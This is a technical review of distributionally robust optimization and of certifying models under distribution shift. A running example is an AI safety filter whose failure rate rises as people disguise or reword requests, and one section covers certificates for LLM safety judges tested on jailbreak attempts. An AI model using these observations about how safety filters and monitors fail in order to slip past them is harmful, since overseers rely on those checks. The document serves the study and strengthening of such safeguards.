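| What may change | Changes covered | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of the three tested kinds, without limit | A | 30% |
| The mix, with at most 5% disguised and 10% borderline requests | A | 1.79% |
| The failure rate of each kind, which may double | C | 1.14% |
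| The failure rate of disguised requests only, up to 60% | C | 0.87% |
| The limited mix and the failure rate of disguised requests, together | A and C, even at once | 3.29% |

Allowing any mix of requests gives the Group DRO set, with the same vacuous bound as before. Allowing every failure rate to double gives the conditional set with $\alpha=0.5$, where $Z$ is the kind of request and $W$ is the outcome. Raising one failure rate from 30% to 60% is a parametric shift of about 1.25 in log-odds.

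If the company expects Change A or Change C but not both, it can allow each change only on its own. The bound is then 1.79%, the larger of the two changes' separate bounds of 1.79% and 0.87%. The KL ball over kinds and outcomes that covers each change separately gives a bound of 3.9%. This is higher than the 3.29% bound for the set that allows both changes together, even though the ball does not contain that combination, which lies at a divergence of 0.051.

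Another way to cover Change C would be to use a hierarchical set over the texts of requests. The company would need a distance between texts that puts every reworded request within the radius of a disguised request from the test.

Change B is outside every set in the table. No mixture of ordinary, borderline and disguised requests contains a new kind, and changing the failure rates of the known kinds does not introduce one.

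### Surprises and written omissions

The main objection to this approach is that people can name only the changes they have thought of, as Change B illustrates. Thams and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, warning that if the specified shifts miss important real changes, the worst-case loss may be "overly optimistic and misleading". A bounded-ratio ball does better in one respect, because it protects every sufficiently large group in the tested population, including those that nobody listed.

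Supporters can reply that every useful set omits some shifts, and that an omission is easier to dispute when the set is described in words. No KL ball around the test mix contains Change B either, but readers can see this only if they know how KL divergence treats a probability of zero. Anyone who works with the filter can read a certificate that lists "ordinary, borderline and disguised requests" and ask about a fourth kind.

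This reply is convincing for omissions that some reader can recognise, but it doesn't help with a method of attack that nobody has imagined. Review may also narrow the set when it should be widened. In the laboratory example, each round removed shifts that the experts found unrealistic, and the reported accuracy rose from 16% to 69%. The procedure has no step for adding a forgotten mechanism. Judging what is realistic is also riskier for the filter than for hospitals, because no hospital wants to test only its healthy patients, while people who disguise requests are looking for the combination that makes the filter fail.

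To allow for surprises, a company could name the changes it expects and also allow any further change of up to 1% in total variation. This would cover Change B without describing it. *MMLA* (2026) proves that if losses lie between 0 and $L_{\max}$, the expected losses under two distributions differ by at most $L_{\max}$ times the total variation between them, so the allowance would add at most one percentage point to the bound. For the limited mix, the bound would rise from 1.79% to about 2.8%, too high for the 2% certificate the company wanted.

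## The case for learning the shape of the set from data

A list of named changes depends on what people can foresee. A forecasting model already in use leaves a record of its errors, and supporters of learned sets argue that this record should determine which distributions the set contains.

The argument for learning the set's shape from data is that a badly shaped set needs a large radius. Suppose a utility's forecasts of how long power cuts last are always two hours too short. An order-1 Wasserstein ball around the forecast contains the true distribution only if its radius is at least two hours. The ball then also contains a distribution in which every cut is two hours shorter than forecast, and another in which a twentieth of cuts last 40 hours longer than forecast. Neither resembles anything in the record. If the utility first adds two hours to every forecast, the radius only has to allow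 for the remaining error.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) makes the same argument about the ground cost. A cost fixed in advance may let the opponent move probability in directions the data do not support, which leads to overcautious decisions. The paper's method, *diagnostic-transport DRO*, corrects the ball around the forecast without changing the forecasting model.

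### Correcting a forecast and the ball around it

The method needs a model that predicts a full distribution for a numerical outcome $y$ in each context $x$. $F_b(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an outcome of at most $y$. The correction uses *calibration pairs*, which are contexts and their outcomes held out from training.

1. For each pair, calculate $u_i=F_b(y_i\mid x_i)$, the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
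2. Estimate the curve $G_x(u)$, the probability that an outcome in context $x$ falls at or below the model's percentile $u$. For a perfect forecast, $G_x(u)=u$.
3. Turn the curve into a map that moves outcomes: $T_x(y)=F_b^{-1}\big(G_x^{-1}(F_b(y\mid x))\mid x\big)$.
4. Apply the map to every distribution in the original Wasserstein ball.

For example, suppose the model assigns a 10% chance to power cuts longer than eight hours, but 20% of the held-out cuts last longer than that. Then $G(0.9)=0.8$. If the model's 80th percentile is five hours, the map moves five hours to eight, and the corrected forecast assigns a 20% chance to cuts longer than eight hours, matching the held-out data.

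The fourth step changes two things at once. The new set is a transport ball around the corrected forecast, with the ground cost

$$c_T(y,y')=\big|T_x^{-1}(y)-T_x^{-1}(y')\big|.$$

The transport distance between two outcomes is now the distance between the points that the map sends to them. It becomes shorter where the map stretches the scale and longer where the map squeezes it. The usual transport dual still applies, so nobody has to construct the new set explicitly.

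Zhou and colleagues prove that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. The true distribution function is $G_x(F_b(y))$ and the corrected one is $\hat G_x(F_b(y))$, so if the estimated curve $\hat G_x$ is never off by more than $r$, neither is the corrected function. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is the area between the two functions, which is at most $r$ times the range of possible outcomes. A similar argument works for the new ground cost. With cuts of up to 48 hours and $r=0.05$, it is enough to set the radius to 2.4 hours plus a small allowance for representing the forecast by a finite number of scenarios.

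The proof assumes that outcomes have a bounded range and continuous distributions, and that someone can supply a valid $r$. The calibration pairs must also be independent of one another and of the training data, and come from the population in which the decision will be used. This last condition matters most for distribution shift. There are no pairs from deployment before launch, so the theorem covers the population that supplied the calibration pairs, and covers deployment only if that population doesn't change afterwards. The method also doesn't apply directly to the request filter, whose outcome is either failure or success. Zhou and colleagues note that discrete outcomes may need a randomised map.

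### What the new ground cost adds

If the model has the wrong form, such as a normal distribution for skewed data, refitting it to more data brings it only to the best normal distribution, which is still some distance from the truth. Any valid ball centred on the model must have a radius at least as large as that distance. If the centre is moved to the corrected forecast, the radius can then shrink towards zero as calibration data accumulate, even with the ordinary ground cost.

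The benefit of the new ground cost is less obvious, and Zhou and colleagues isolate it with a small example. A buyer chooses a stock level between 0 and 1. Each unit of stock costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 20. The model forecasts a demand of 0.5, which the correction raises to 0.8. With a radius of 0.015 and the ordinary ground cost, the buyer must order the maximum, at a guaranteed cost of 1.00. With the new ground cost, the best order is 0.90 and the guaranteed cost falls to 0.96.

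The saving comes from protecting less against high demand. Moving probability from the corrected forecast to maximum demand has a ground cost of 0.2 per unit under the ordinary choice and 0.5 under the new one. The first ball therefore includes shifts that move up to 7.5% of the probability to the maximum, and the second only up to 3%. If demand later rises so that it has a 7% probability of being at the maximum, the order of 0.90 costs 1.04 on average, which exceeds its certified bound.

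This happens whenever the correction raises a forecast within a fixed range, because the map compresses the outcomes above the forecast into a smaller space. So when past outcomes were higher than forecast, the opponent must use more of the ball's radius to raise outcomes further. But the uncorrected ball would also have allowed only 3%, so the comparison is evidence against changing the ground cost, not against the correction as a whole.

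### Simulated outcomes and power outages

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems with the same costs as in the stock example. The forecasting model was a normal distribution with constant spread, fitted to 1,000 observations. In one problem, the centre of the distribution rose from 0.42 to 0.57 after training. In the other three, the distribution did not shift, but the model had the wrong form. The true spread varied with the context in one, the distribution was skewed in another, and in the third, 8% of outcomes formed a separate cluster near 0.84 while the rest were near 0.33. The correction used between 100 and 6,400 further observations, and they repeated each test 100 times.

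After the simple rise, a retrained model eventually did about as well as the corrected one. In the other problems, retraining could not remove the error, and the corrected methods had consistently lower *regret*, which measures how much worse a decision is than the best possible one. Changing the ground cost as well as the centre helped most when there was a rare cluster. However, the retrained model kept its 1,000 old observations, which put it at a disadvantage after the rise. The calibration data also came from the same distribution as the final evaluation, so none of these problems tests the correction on a shift missing from its calibration data.

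The power-outage study is closer to deployment. Zhou and colleagues fitted a model to outages in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2016, then made monthly decisions from January 2017 to August 2024 using only earlier records. The evaluation covered 5,046 outages at six representative substations. Preparing for an hour of outage cost a tenth as much as being an hour short. For most of the period, the corrected methods had much lower and steadier regret than either the fixed model or one refitted every month. The advantage also held for severe outages, those longer than about 6.7 hours.

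This is good evidence that monthly correction can keep up with gradual change. It is weaker evidence for reshaping the set, since the full method generally did only "at least as well" as versions that moved only the centre or used no ambiguity set. The theorem also doesn't cover this study, because the training and calibration data overlap in 2016. In addition, Zhou and colleagues tuned the radius so that average losses stayed below the bound about 90% of the time, which is not the same as the set containing the true distribution.

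### Good decisions without coverage

A set can lead to good decisions without containing the deployment distribution, because it only has to push the decision in a useful direction. Research on *decision-focused* sets, which are trained on the loss of the final decision, shows how much aiming for good decisions can differ from aiming to contain that distribution.

In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network to choose both the centre and the radius of a Wasserstein ball for each day's stock returns. The training objective favours profitable decisions and small radii, and includes a calibration loss that pushes the radius to exceed the forecast error on 90% of days. On 515 test days with 20 American stocks, the method had an annualised return of 26.3%, compared with 27.5% for the same forecasts with a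 fixed radius and 6.9% for an equal split among the stocks. Its average radius was about a third smaller than the fixed one.

The forecast error was within the learned radius on only 75.5% of days. Guo attributes the shortfall to giving up exact coverage for better performance and a smaller radius, and recommends a separate adjustment where strict coverage matters. When Guo removed the calibration loss, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. Removing the final training on decisions hardly changed coverage or returns. Calibration therefore mattered much more than decision-focused training in this experiment, which covers only one stretch of market history. Even 90% coverage would have described single days' returns, not whether the ball contained their distribution. Guo also proposes learning the ground cost, but the experiment uses ordinary Euclidean distance.

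*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* trains the ground cost. In its portfolio example, the cost is $\lVert L^\top(z-z')\rVert^2$, where the matrix $L$ determines how heavily movement in each direction is weighted. An inner step finds the best robust decision for a given $L$, and an outer step adjusts $L$ to lower the worst-case loss. Without another constraint, the outer step could weight harmful directions so heavily that the set excluded the true distribution. The method therefore draws new samples from the data with replacement and penalises any $L$ that leaves too many of them outside the set.

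In simulations of 50 markets with three assets each, training lowered, on average, both the worst-case loss and the actual loss in bad outcomes. The gains were larger for smaller samples. The trained sets still contained the true distribution with high probability, but without the resampling check, they could shrink until they excluded it. No theorem yet guarantees coverage with the check, and the check measures only sampling error because every resample comes from the same data.

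### A separate budget for each region

With a single radius, the opponent can use the whole transport budget wherever it does the most harm. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) instead divide the possible outcomes into regions and give each region its own budget for moving probability that starts there. Each region therefore has its own multiplier $\lambda_k$ in the dual.

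Their test places two fire stations, each responsible for one district, in a simulated city. Using 100 recorded incidents, they compared an ordinary ball of radius 0.319 with a set whose three regions had budgets of 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. Over 100 trials, the local set gave a better location 93 times for one station and 68 times for the other. The improvement came from preventing the opponent from using the whole budget in one region, not from a smaller total budget, since the local budgets add up to 0.404, more than the single radius.

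But real shifts may be concentrated in one region. A shift that requires 0.2 of transport out of the first region is inside the ordinary ball but outside the local set. Papagoudis and Boskos chose the budgets by simulating a known family of distributions that included the true one, with a target confidence of 70%. They leave finite-sample guarantees to future work, so the method currently depends on knowing that family.

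### Distributions that a generative model can produce

Generative models can also be used to keep implausible data out of the set. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic data by removing noise step by step. Their set contains every distribution the model can produce while its training loss on the original data stays below a limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* extends this to other generative models. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses a diffusion set to train models whose forecasts are used in a later decision.

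An algorithm searches for the worst case by adjusting the generative model's parameters $\theta$ to produce data on which the predictor has a higher loss. If the generative model's error on the original data exceeds the limit, the algorithm increases the penalty on that error. It then trains the predictor on the generated data and repeats.

The limit on training loss also limits $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P_\theta)$, up to terms that do not depend on $\theta$. This is KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so it allows outcomes that are not in the data, however extreme. The hope is that a generative model trained on real data will not produce absurd outcomes.

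Wen and Yang tested the idea on electricity forecasts. They trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 other combinations of region and year, including Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The later paper gives these squared errors:

| Training method | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
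| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with added synthetic data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Wasserstein ball over a generative model's internal features | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Diffusion ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The diffusion set gave the lowest error on all 14 test sets. Unlike the simulations above, this experiment used real shifts absent from the training data, so it is the strongest evidence here that a learned set can improve performance on unfamiliar data. Adding synthetic data to ordinary training achieved about 60% of the improvement, so much of the benefit may come from the generated data rather than the search for a worst case.

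None of this shows that the set contained Queensland's distribution. The theorems prove that the search converges and that every distribution in the set is close to the nominal one. Coverage requires every plausible deployment distribution to be in the set, which they do not prove. The later paper does consider models that can produce a distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of any possible test distribution, and this approximation adds an error proportional to $\Gamma$. But someone would have to justify that assumption for data nobody has seen, and show that this nearby distribution also satisfies the limit on training loss.

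### Shifts that the record does not contain

The main objection to learned sets is that they may shrink in the direction of the next shift. With the original ground cost, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.04 over the request filter's three tested kinds of request covers Change A, the rise in disguised requests from 1% to 5%, and bounds the failure rate at 2.81%. If a training procedure raised the cost of turning any request into a disguised one to 10, because such moves do the most harm, the bound would fall to 0.72%.

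The resampling check would not detect the problem. In repeated samples of 10,000 test requests, the share of disguised requests typically varies by about 0.1 percentage points, so well over 99% of the samples stay inside the new ball. Change A, which the company was worried about, would raise the failure rate to 1.77%. But it is now at a distance of 0.4, ten times the radius, so the company's tighter certificate would no longer cover it.

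Supporters can reply that a hand-chosen ground cost may also exclude the next shift, and that a learned set can at least be updated. The outage study supports this argument for conditions that change gradually. The argument is weaker for the filter, because people who find a new disguise can exploit it before the company collects and labels enough examples to correct the set.

The case for learning the centre is stronger than the case for learning the ground cost. Correcting a known error in the forecast removes the need for a large radius, but a learned ground cost can remove protection against shifts that don't appear in the data. A company could correct the centre and keep the ordinary ground cost. In the stock example, this would raise the guaranteed cost from 0.96 to 1.00, and the certificate would still hold if 7% of demand moved to its maximum.

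## The case against fixing a set in advance

People must decide where an ambiguity set ends before anyone has seen the shift, whether they choose the set by hand or learn it from data. Two alternatives avoid this decision. One limits how fast the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from the test data, however far it moves. The other certifies a single stated distribution and requires a new certificate whenever that distribution changes.

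### A limit on how fast the loss grows

Long and colleagues introduced *robust satisficing* in 2023. The user chooses an acceptable average loss $\tau$ instead of a radius, and the method finds the decision $x$ with the smallest $k$ in

$$k_\tau=\min_{x,\;k\ge 0}\,k\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_Q[\ell_x(Z)]\le\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\ \text{ for every } Q.$$

The *fragility* $k_\tau$ is the most that the loss can exceed $\tau$ per unit of distance. Since the condition must also hold when $Q=\hat P$, $\tau$ cannot be lower than the best average loss achievable on the sample. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the difference between $\tau$ and that best loss. A larger tolerance allows a higher average loss on the sample in order to reduce fragility.

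This guarantee covers every distribution, but it still depends on a metric. Suppose the company applies it to its finished filter, with $\tau$ set to 2% and the same two ground costs as before. The transport dual gives the smallest valid $k$.

| | New kind remote | New kind nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility, in percentage points per unit of distance | 29.6 | 116.6 |
| Limit on the failure rate after Change A | 3.19% | 6.66% |
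| Limit on the failure rate after Change B | 3.48% | 2.58% |

Both columns use the same filter and target. The fragility differs by a factor of four only because of a judgement about how close an unseen kind of request is to an ordinary one. Both columns also use an assumed 60% failure rate for the new kind. The 2% limit applies only to the test mix, because the limit rises as the mix of requests moves away from it.

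If the company knew the distance to the deployment distribution, a Wasserstein ball of that radius would never give a worse bound for a finished system than satisficing does. For Change A with the new kind remote, the ball's bound is 2.81%, compared with 3.19% for satisficing. The company could also publish the ball's bound for a whole range of radii, which would cover every distance, as satisficing does, and be at least as tight. The stronger argument for satisficing is therefore about training, where it can lead to a different decision.

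### When satisficing does better than a ball

Li and colleagues bound the excess loss at deployment for DRO, and there are corresponding bounds for ordinary training and satisficing. The remainder is of similar size in all three bounds, so the comparison depends on the shift term and the robustness penalty. $S$ denotes the source distribution and $T$ the deployment distribution.

| Method | Term for the shift | Penalty |
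|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $L\,W_1(S,T)$ | none |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L$ times the distance from $T$ to the ball | rise in the worst-case loss over the ball |
| Satisficing | $k_\tau\,W_1(S,T)$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Satisficing reduces the loss added per unit of distance, since $k_\tau$ is never larger than $L$, whereas DRO reduces the distance that counts.

In a small example from the same paper, the loss is $|1-xz|$, the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and every source observation is $z=1$. Ordinary training and DRO with any radius below 1 both give $x=1$, while satisficing with $\varepsilon=0.6$ gives $x=0.4$. If every observation at deployment is $z=3$, the first two methods have a loss of 2, and satisficing has a loss of 0.2, within its bound of 1.4. But if nothing shifts, satisficing has a loss of 0.6 and the others have none.

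Li and colleagues then compare the two methods when the user knows how far the distribution will move but not in which direction. DRO can use that distance as its radius, so its shift term disappears. For satisficing, they set $\tau$ to the highest loss that the ordinarily trained decision could have at that distance. The two penalties are then equal up to sampling error, but satisficing keeps its shift term. In their simulation of a newsvendor with two products and 500 random directions of shift, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training.

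The comparison changes if the user knows the direction but has to guess the distance. Satisficing then has the smaller penalty, because it prepares for the guessed distribution and not for the worst one equally far away. It also has the smaller shift term if

$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\le 1-\frac{k_\tau}{L}.$$

For example, if $k_\tau$ is half of $L$, the guess must be at most half the true distance. When the guess is correct or too high, DRO has no shift term but has a larger penalty, and the bounds do not determine which method is better.

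A simulation with ten shops gave similar results. The shops ordered stock in advance and paid 30 per unit for emergency orders, and demand rose by more or less than expected. When the guess was far too low, satisficing cost less than DRO. When it was too high, DRO overstocked and did worse than both other methods if advance stock cost 5 per unit, but it could do better than satisficing at 20.

These comparisons are limited because a lower upper bound on loss does not guarantee a lower loss, and because the DRO set in the newsvendor test contained only normal distributions with shifted means. Li and colleagues restricted the set because the full Wasserstein ball of order 1 gives the same order quantity as ordinary training. Still, satisficing looks useful for someone who knows what kind of shift to expect but worries about underestimating its size. It might suit a company that expects more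 disguised requests, but not one facing a new kind of request.

### A certificate for one stated distribution

The second alternative makes no claim about shifted distributions. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges, which are language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They state that the certificate applies only if the following stay the same between certification and deployment: the weights of the model that generates the responses, its decoding procedure (how it picks words from its predicted probabilities), its system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts.

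The method adapts an existing judge by training a small set of extra parameters, called an adaptor, on $n$ labelled examples. It then compresses the adaptor into a code of $b$ bits, which includes a header giving the code's length. Let $\hat R$ be the judge's error rate on those same examples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate $R$ satisfies

$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{R}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R}\;\le\;\frac{b\ln 2+\ln\!\big((2+\sqrt{2n})/0.05\big)}{n}.$$

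The left side is the KL divergence between the two error rates, and the certified error is the largest $R$ that satisfies the inequality. A short code can store little about the examples, so the same data can be used for both training and certification. One adaptor takes 80 bits, or 91 with the header. If such a judge misjudged 15% of the examples, its certified error would be about 34% with 792 examples and 16% with 300,567.

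On BeaverTails, a dataset of that larger size, Lamb and colleagues certify upper bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on the error rates of five judges, so even the best bound allows about one mistake in six. With a standard adaptor, whose code takes at least 800,000 bits, the bound is 100%. They also get informative bounds from the 792 examples in Egida, a collection of attempts to make models ignore their safety training. A certificate for one distribution can therefore cover attacks, as long as future attacks come from the same distribution.

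The conditions in this approach are easy to understand. An engineer can check whether the system prompt has changed, but nobody can tell by looking whether traffic has moved by 0.04 in Wasserstein distance. However, the certificate lapses even after mild changes. In the filter example, Changes A, B and C would each invalidate it, although the failure rate stays below 2% after all three.

### The cost of certifying again

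Lamb and colleagues need only one pass over labelled examples from the new distribution if the adaptor stays fixed. Collecting those labels may be the expensive part. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels it takes to certify systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise pass the case on. If the target is at least 90% correct answers and the true figure is 95%, 179 labelled answers give an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate at 95% confidence. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 per group. If only 91% of answers are correct, that rises to 13,407 per group.

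Certifying again can be much harder than certifying the first time. By the same calculation, at the filter's original failure rate of 0.57%, the company needs about 390 labelled requests for an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is below 2%. After Change A the rate is 1.77%, which is still within the limit but much closer to it, and the company would need more than 20,000 labelled requests for the same chance.

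A system can also keep its certificate by becoming less useful. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) mark sentences in machine-written medical summaries that the patient's record may not support. They aim for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that isn't marked. When they tried three other models for writing the summaries, recalibrating for each, this rate stayed between 11.1% and 14.5%, but the share of sentences that clinicians would have to check rose from about 14% to between 37% and 62%.

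Bedi and colleagues warn against taking this to show that old thresholds can simply transfer to a new model. They report that transfer to documents of a different kind or length is less reliable without recalibration. They also used a language model to label the calibration data, which makes recertification cheaper but adds another assumption. When they simulated labelling errors that coincided with the sentence-scoring model's mistakes, the rate of summaries with a missed error reached 27% on one dataset.

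### How long a change can go unnoticed

Someone has to notice a change before certifying again. Priye and colleagues tested how a system that sorts users' requests by intent performs in the meantime. In one test, they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. With its old threshold, the system was right on only 75.3% of the requests it answered.

Reweighting the old data by the exact change in shares brought accuracy on answered requests back up to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When Priye and colleagues estimated the change instead, the system answered 68.7% of requests and was right on 86.7% of those. A company would usually have to estimate the change too.

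In another test, the requests stayed the same but some confident, correct answers became wrong. Reweighting cannot repair this Y|X-shift because the inputs have not changed. When 5% of these answers became wrong, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, and the system answered about half of all requests. At 10%, no certificate was possible and the system stopped answering. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

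The filter's failures are even rarer, so a change in their frequency takes longer to detect. Suppose the company labels 100 random requests a day and runs one test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, it needs about 450 labels (five days) after Change A and nearly 5,000 (seven weeks) after Change C. Testing every day would require more labels to keep the same false-alarm rate. The company could detect Change C sooner by concentrating its labels on disguised requests, but only if it already knew to look there.

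### Auditing each batch before acting on it

One way to avoid periods the guarantee doesn't cover is to certify the cases at hand instead of a distribution. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, does this for power grids. Operators need to know whether the failure of any single line would overload another. Fully simulating every possible failure is slow, so they often use a quick approximate score to decide which simulations to skip. The score can become misleading when a new controller runs the grid differently.

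Manoharan's method starts afresh each time the controller proposes a new operating point:

1. Score every possible line failure with the quick approximation.
2. Run the full simulation on a random sample of them.
3. Use the sample to find a score below which, with 90% confidence, at most 15% of failures would cause an overload.
4. Simulate every failure above that score, and skip the unsampled ones below it.

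The guarantee holds under any shift because the list of possible failures is fixed before sampling begins. Only the choice of sample is random, so the proof requires no assumptions about past data or the accuracy of the score. If the score is inaccurate, the method runs more simulations.

In a model of the European grid with a new controller, 67.1% of the failures skipped under a threshold calibrated on old data caused overloads, compared with 1.1% with fresh audits. On a smaller grid with a different controller change, the rates were 16.6% with old data and 4.3% with fresh audits. The method normally avoided 29% to 75% of the simulations, but only about 16% in this second test. The guarantee limits only the rate of overloads among skipped failures, so any one of them may still be dangerous.

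Showing that the failure rate is below a limit takes a minimum number of sampled cases, even if none of them fails. If $n$ sampled cases contain no failure, the failure rate is below $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ once $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$. The grid needs at least 15 sampled cases for its 15% limit. The filter might require a 2% limit at 95% confidence, which takes 149 cases. At the filter's original failure rate, a sample of that size would contain a failure more than half the time.

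A batch certificate for the filter would cover Changes A, B and C, but the company would have to hold every request until reviewers had labelled the sample. The wait is practical for a grid, where Manoharan reports that a full simulation gives a trusted answer in about 12 milliseconds, but much less so for a conversation, where a person may need minutes to judge one request. If the company let the requests through first, the certificate would describe only past traffic.

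### Who makes the change

The case for recertification is stronger when the company itself causes the change, by replacing a model, rewriting a system prompt or altering the decoding procedure. The company decides when to make these changes, so it can keep the old version running until the new one has its own certificate. Certifying one distribution is then more honest than choosing a wide set, because few people could say in advance how far a new model would move the distribution of responses.

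Users change their prompts without telling anyone, and all three changes to the filter's traffic happen this way. A KL ball of radius 0.041 over kinds of request would cover Change A from the first day, whereas a certificate for the test mix alone would leave it uncovered for about five days plus the time to recertify. Neither would cover Change B or C. With the narrower certificate, it is at least clear that any change in prompts matters, but that helps only if the company keeps sampling its traffic. The delay does the most harm when people are looking for weaknesses, since they can switch to another disguise as soon as the company has recertified.

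A company could also combine the two approaches by certifying a set just large enough to cover the changes it expects before the next audit, with a radius based on past shifts, and giving the certificate an expiry date. It could then state in its safety case, the documented argument for deploying the system, what happens if the audit is late or fails. Blocking every doubtful request would limit the danger while the filter ran without a valid certificate, but it would also block many harmless requests.

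## Whether real shifts fall inside the sets, and whether the choice matters

A radius based on past shifts helps only if the next shift is of a kind the set allows. Many of the sets above let the mix of inputs change but hold the outcome for each input fixed, so it matters how often the outcome for a given input changes in practice. Researchers have measured this by comparing labeled data from different places and periods.

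### Splitting a drop in performance

Cai and colleagues call their method DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". It divides a model's extra loss between X-shift and Y|X-shift. To compare outcomes, it uses a *shared distribution* $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common both before and after the shift. If $P$ is the distribution before the shift and $Q$ the one after it,

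$$E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]=\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first bracket changes the inputs from $P$ to $S$ and keeps the old outcomes. The middle term keeps the inputs at $S$ and changes the outcomes, so it measures the Y|X-shift. The last bracket changes the inputs from $S$ to $Q$ and keeps the new outcomes. It is large when the model fails on inputs that were rare or absent before.

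Cai and colleagues give $S$ a density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs before and after the shift. This density is zero wherever $p$ or $q$ is zero. The analyst doesn't have to estimate $p$ and $q$, and can instead train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Each old case then gets a weight that increases with its predicted probability of being new, and each new case gets a weight that increases with its predicted probability of being old. Cases that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence therefore get little weight.

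Here is the split for the filter, in percentage points of the failure rate:

| | Old inputs to shared inputs | Changed outcomes | Shared inputs to new inputs | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.21 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| Change B | 0.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change C, requests logged by kind | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Change C, requests logged by text | −0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The test did contain disguised requests, but they were rare compared with afterwards, so most of Change A falls in the third column. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two X-shift terms can be arbitrary, so adding them together is safer.

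The last row assumes that the test contains nothing like the reworded requests but still contains texts like the others. Change C then counts entirely as an X-shift. The share of a drop attributed to Y|X, such as 89%, therefore depends partly on which variables somebody recorded.

Another limitation is that if outcomes worsen mainly for inputs that were rare before the shift, the method puts the change in the last bracket and counts it as an X-shift. The choice of $S$ also affects the numbers, although Cai and colleagues found that it had little effect on their broad conclusions.

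### Outcomes change more often than inputs

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest application of DISDE, a benchmark called WhyShift built from American census data and traffic records. The 2023 version has five datasets and includes 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Y|X-shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of those pairs.

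The table lists seven shifts from the 2023 benchmark and an eighth case, South Dakota. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed outcomes | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
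| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

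Liu, Wang and colleagues created the last shift by resampling Californians by age, because they had found few natural cases in which X-shift dominated. The only natural case of this kind in the table is the change over time.

The August 2025 revision, by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, is larger. It covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and about 90,000 model configurations. Y|X-shifts are still the most common type.

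These percentages don't estimate how often deployed systems meet each type of shift. Most of the pairs compare one place with another, while many deployed systems stay in one place and face shifts over time. The 2023 figure of 87.2% also covers only pairs with a large drop, and large drops are more likely when outcomes have changed.

Still, certificates that hold outcomes fixed would not have covered the shift in most of these cases, because no ball over inputs alone, whatever its divergence, ground cost or radius, would have contained the new distribution.

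### California to Puerto Rico

The 2023 version examines one Y|X-shift in detail and shows what can be done about it. The task is to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on data from 20,000 Californians using XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. The model was right for 81.7% of people in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico.

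To find where the outcomes differed, they fitted the best model for each place on the shared inputs, then trained a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The tree identified full-time workers with a college education in occupations such as management, finance and law.

They then added a census variable about language. Accuracy hardly changed in California, at 81.8%, but rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico, so the drop between the two shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Presumably California has enough people with similar language answers for the model to learn what those answers imply about income.

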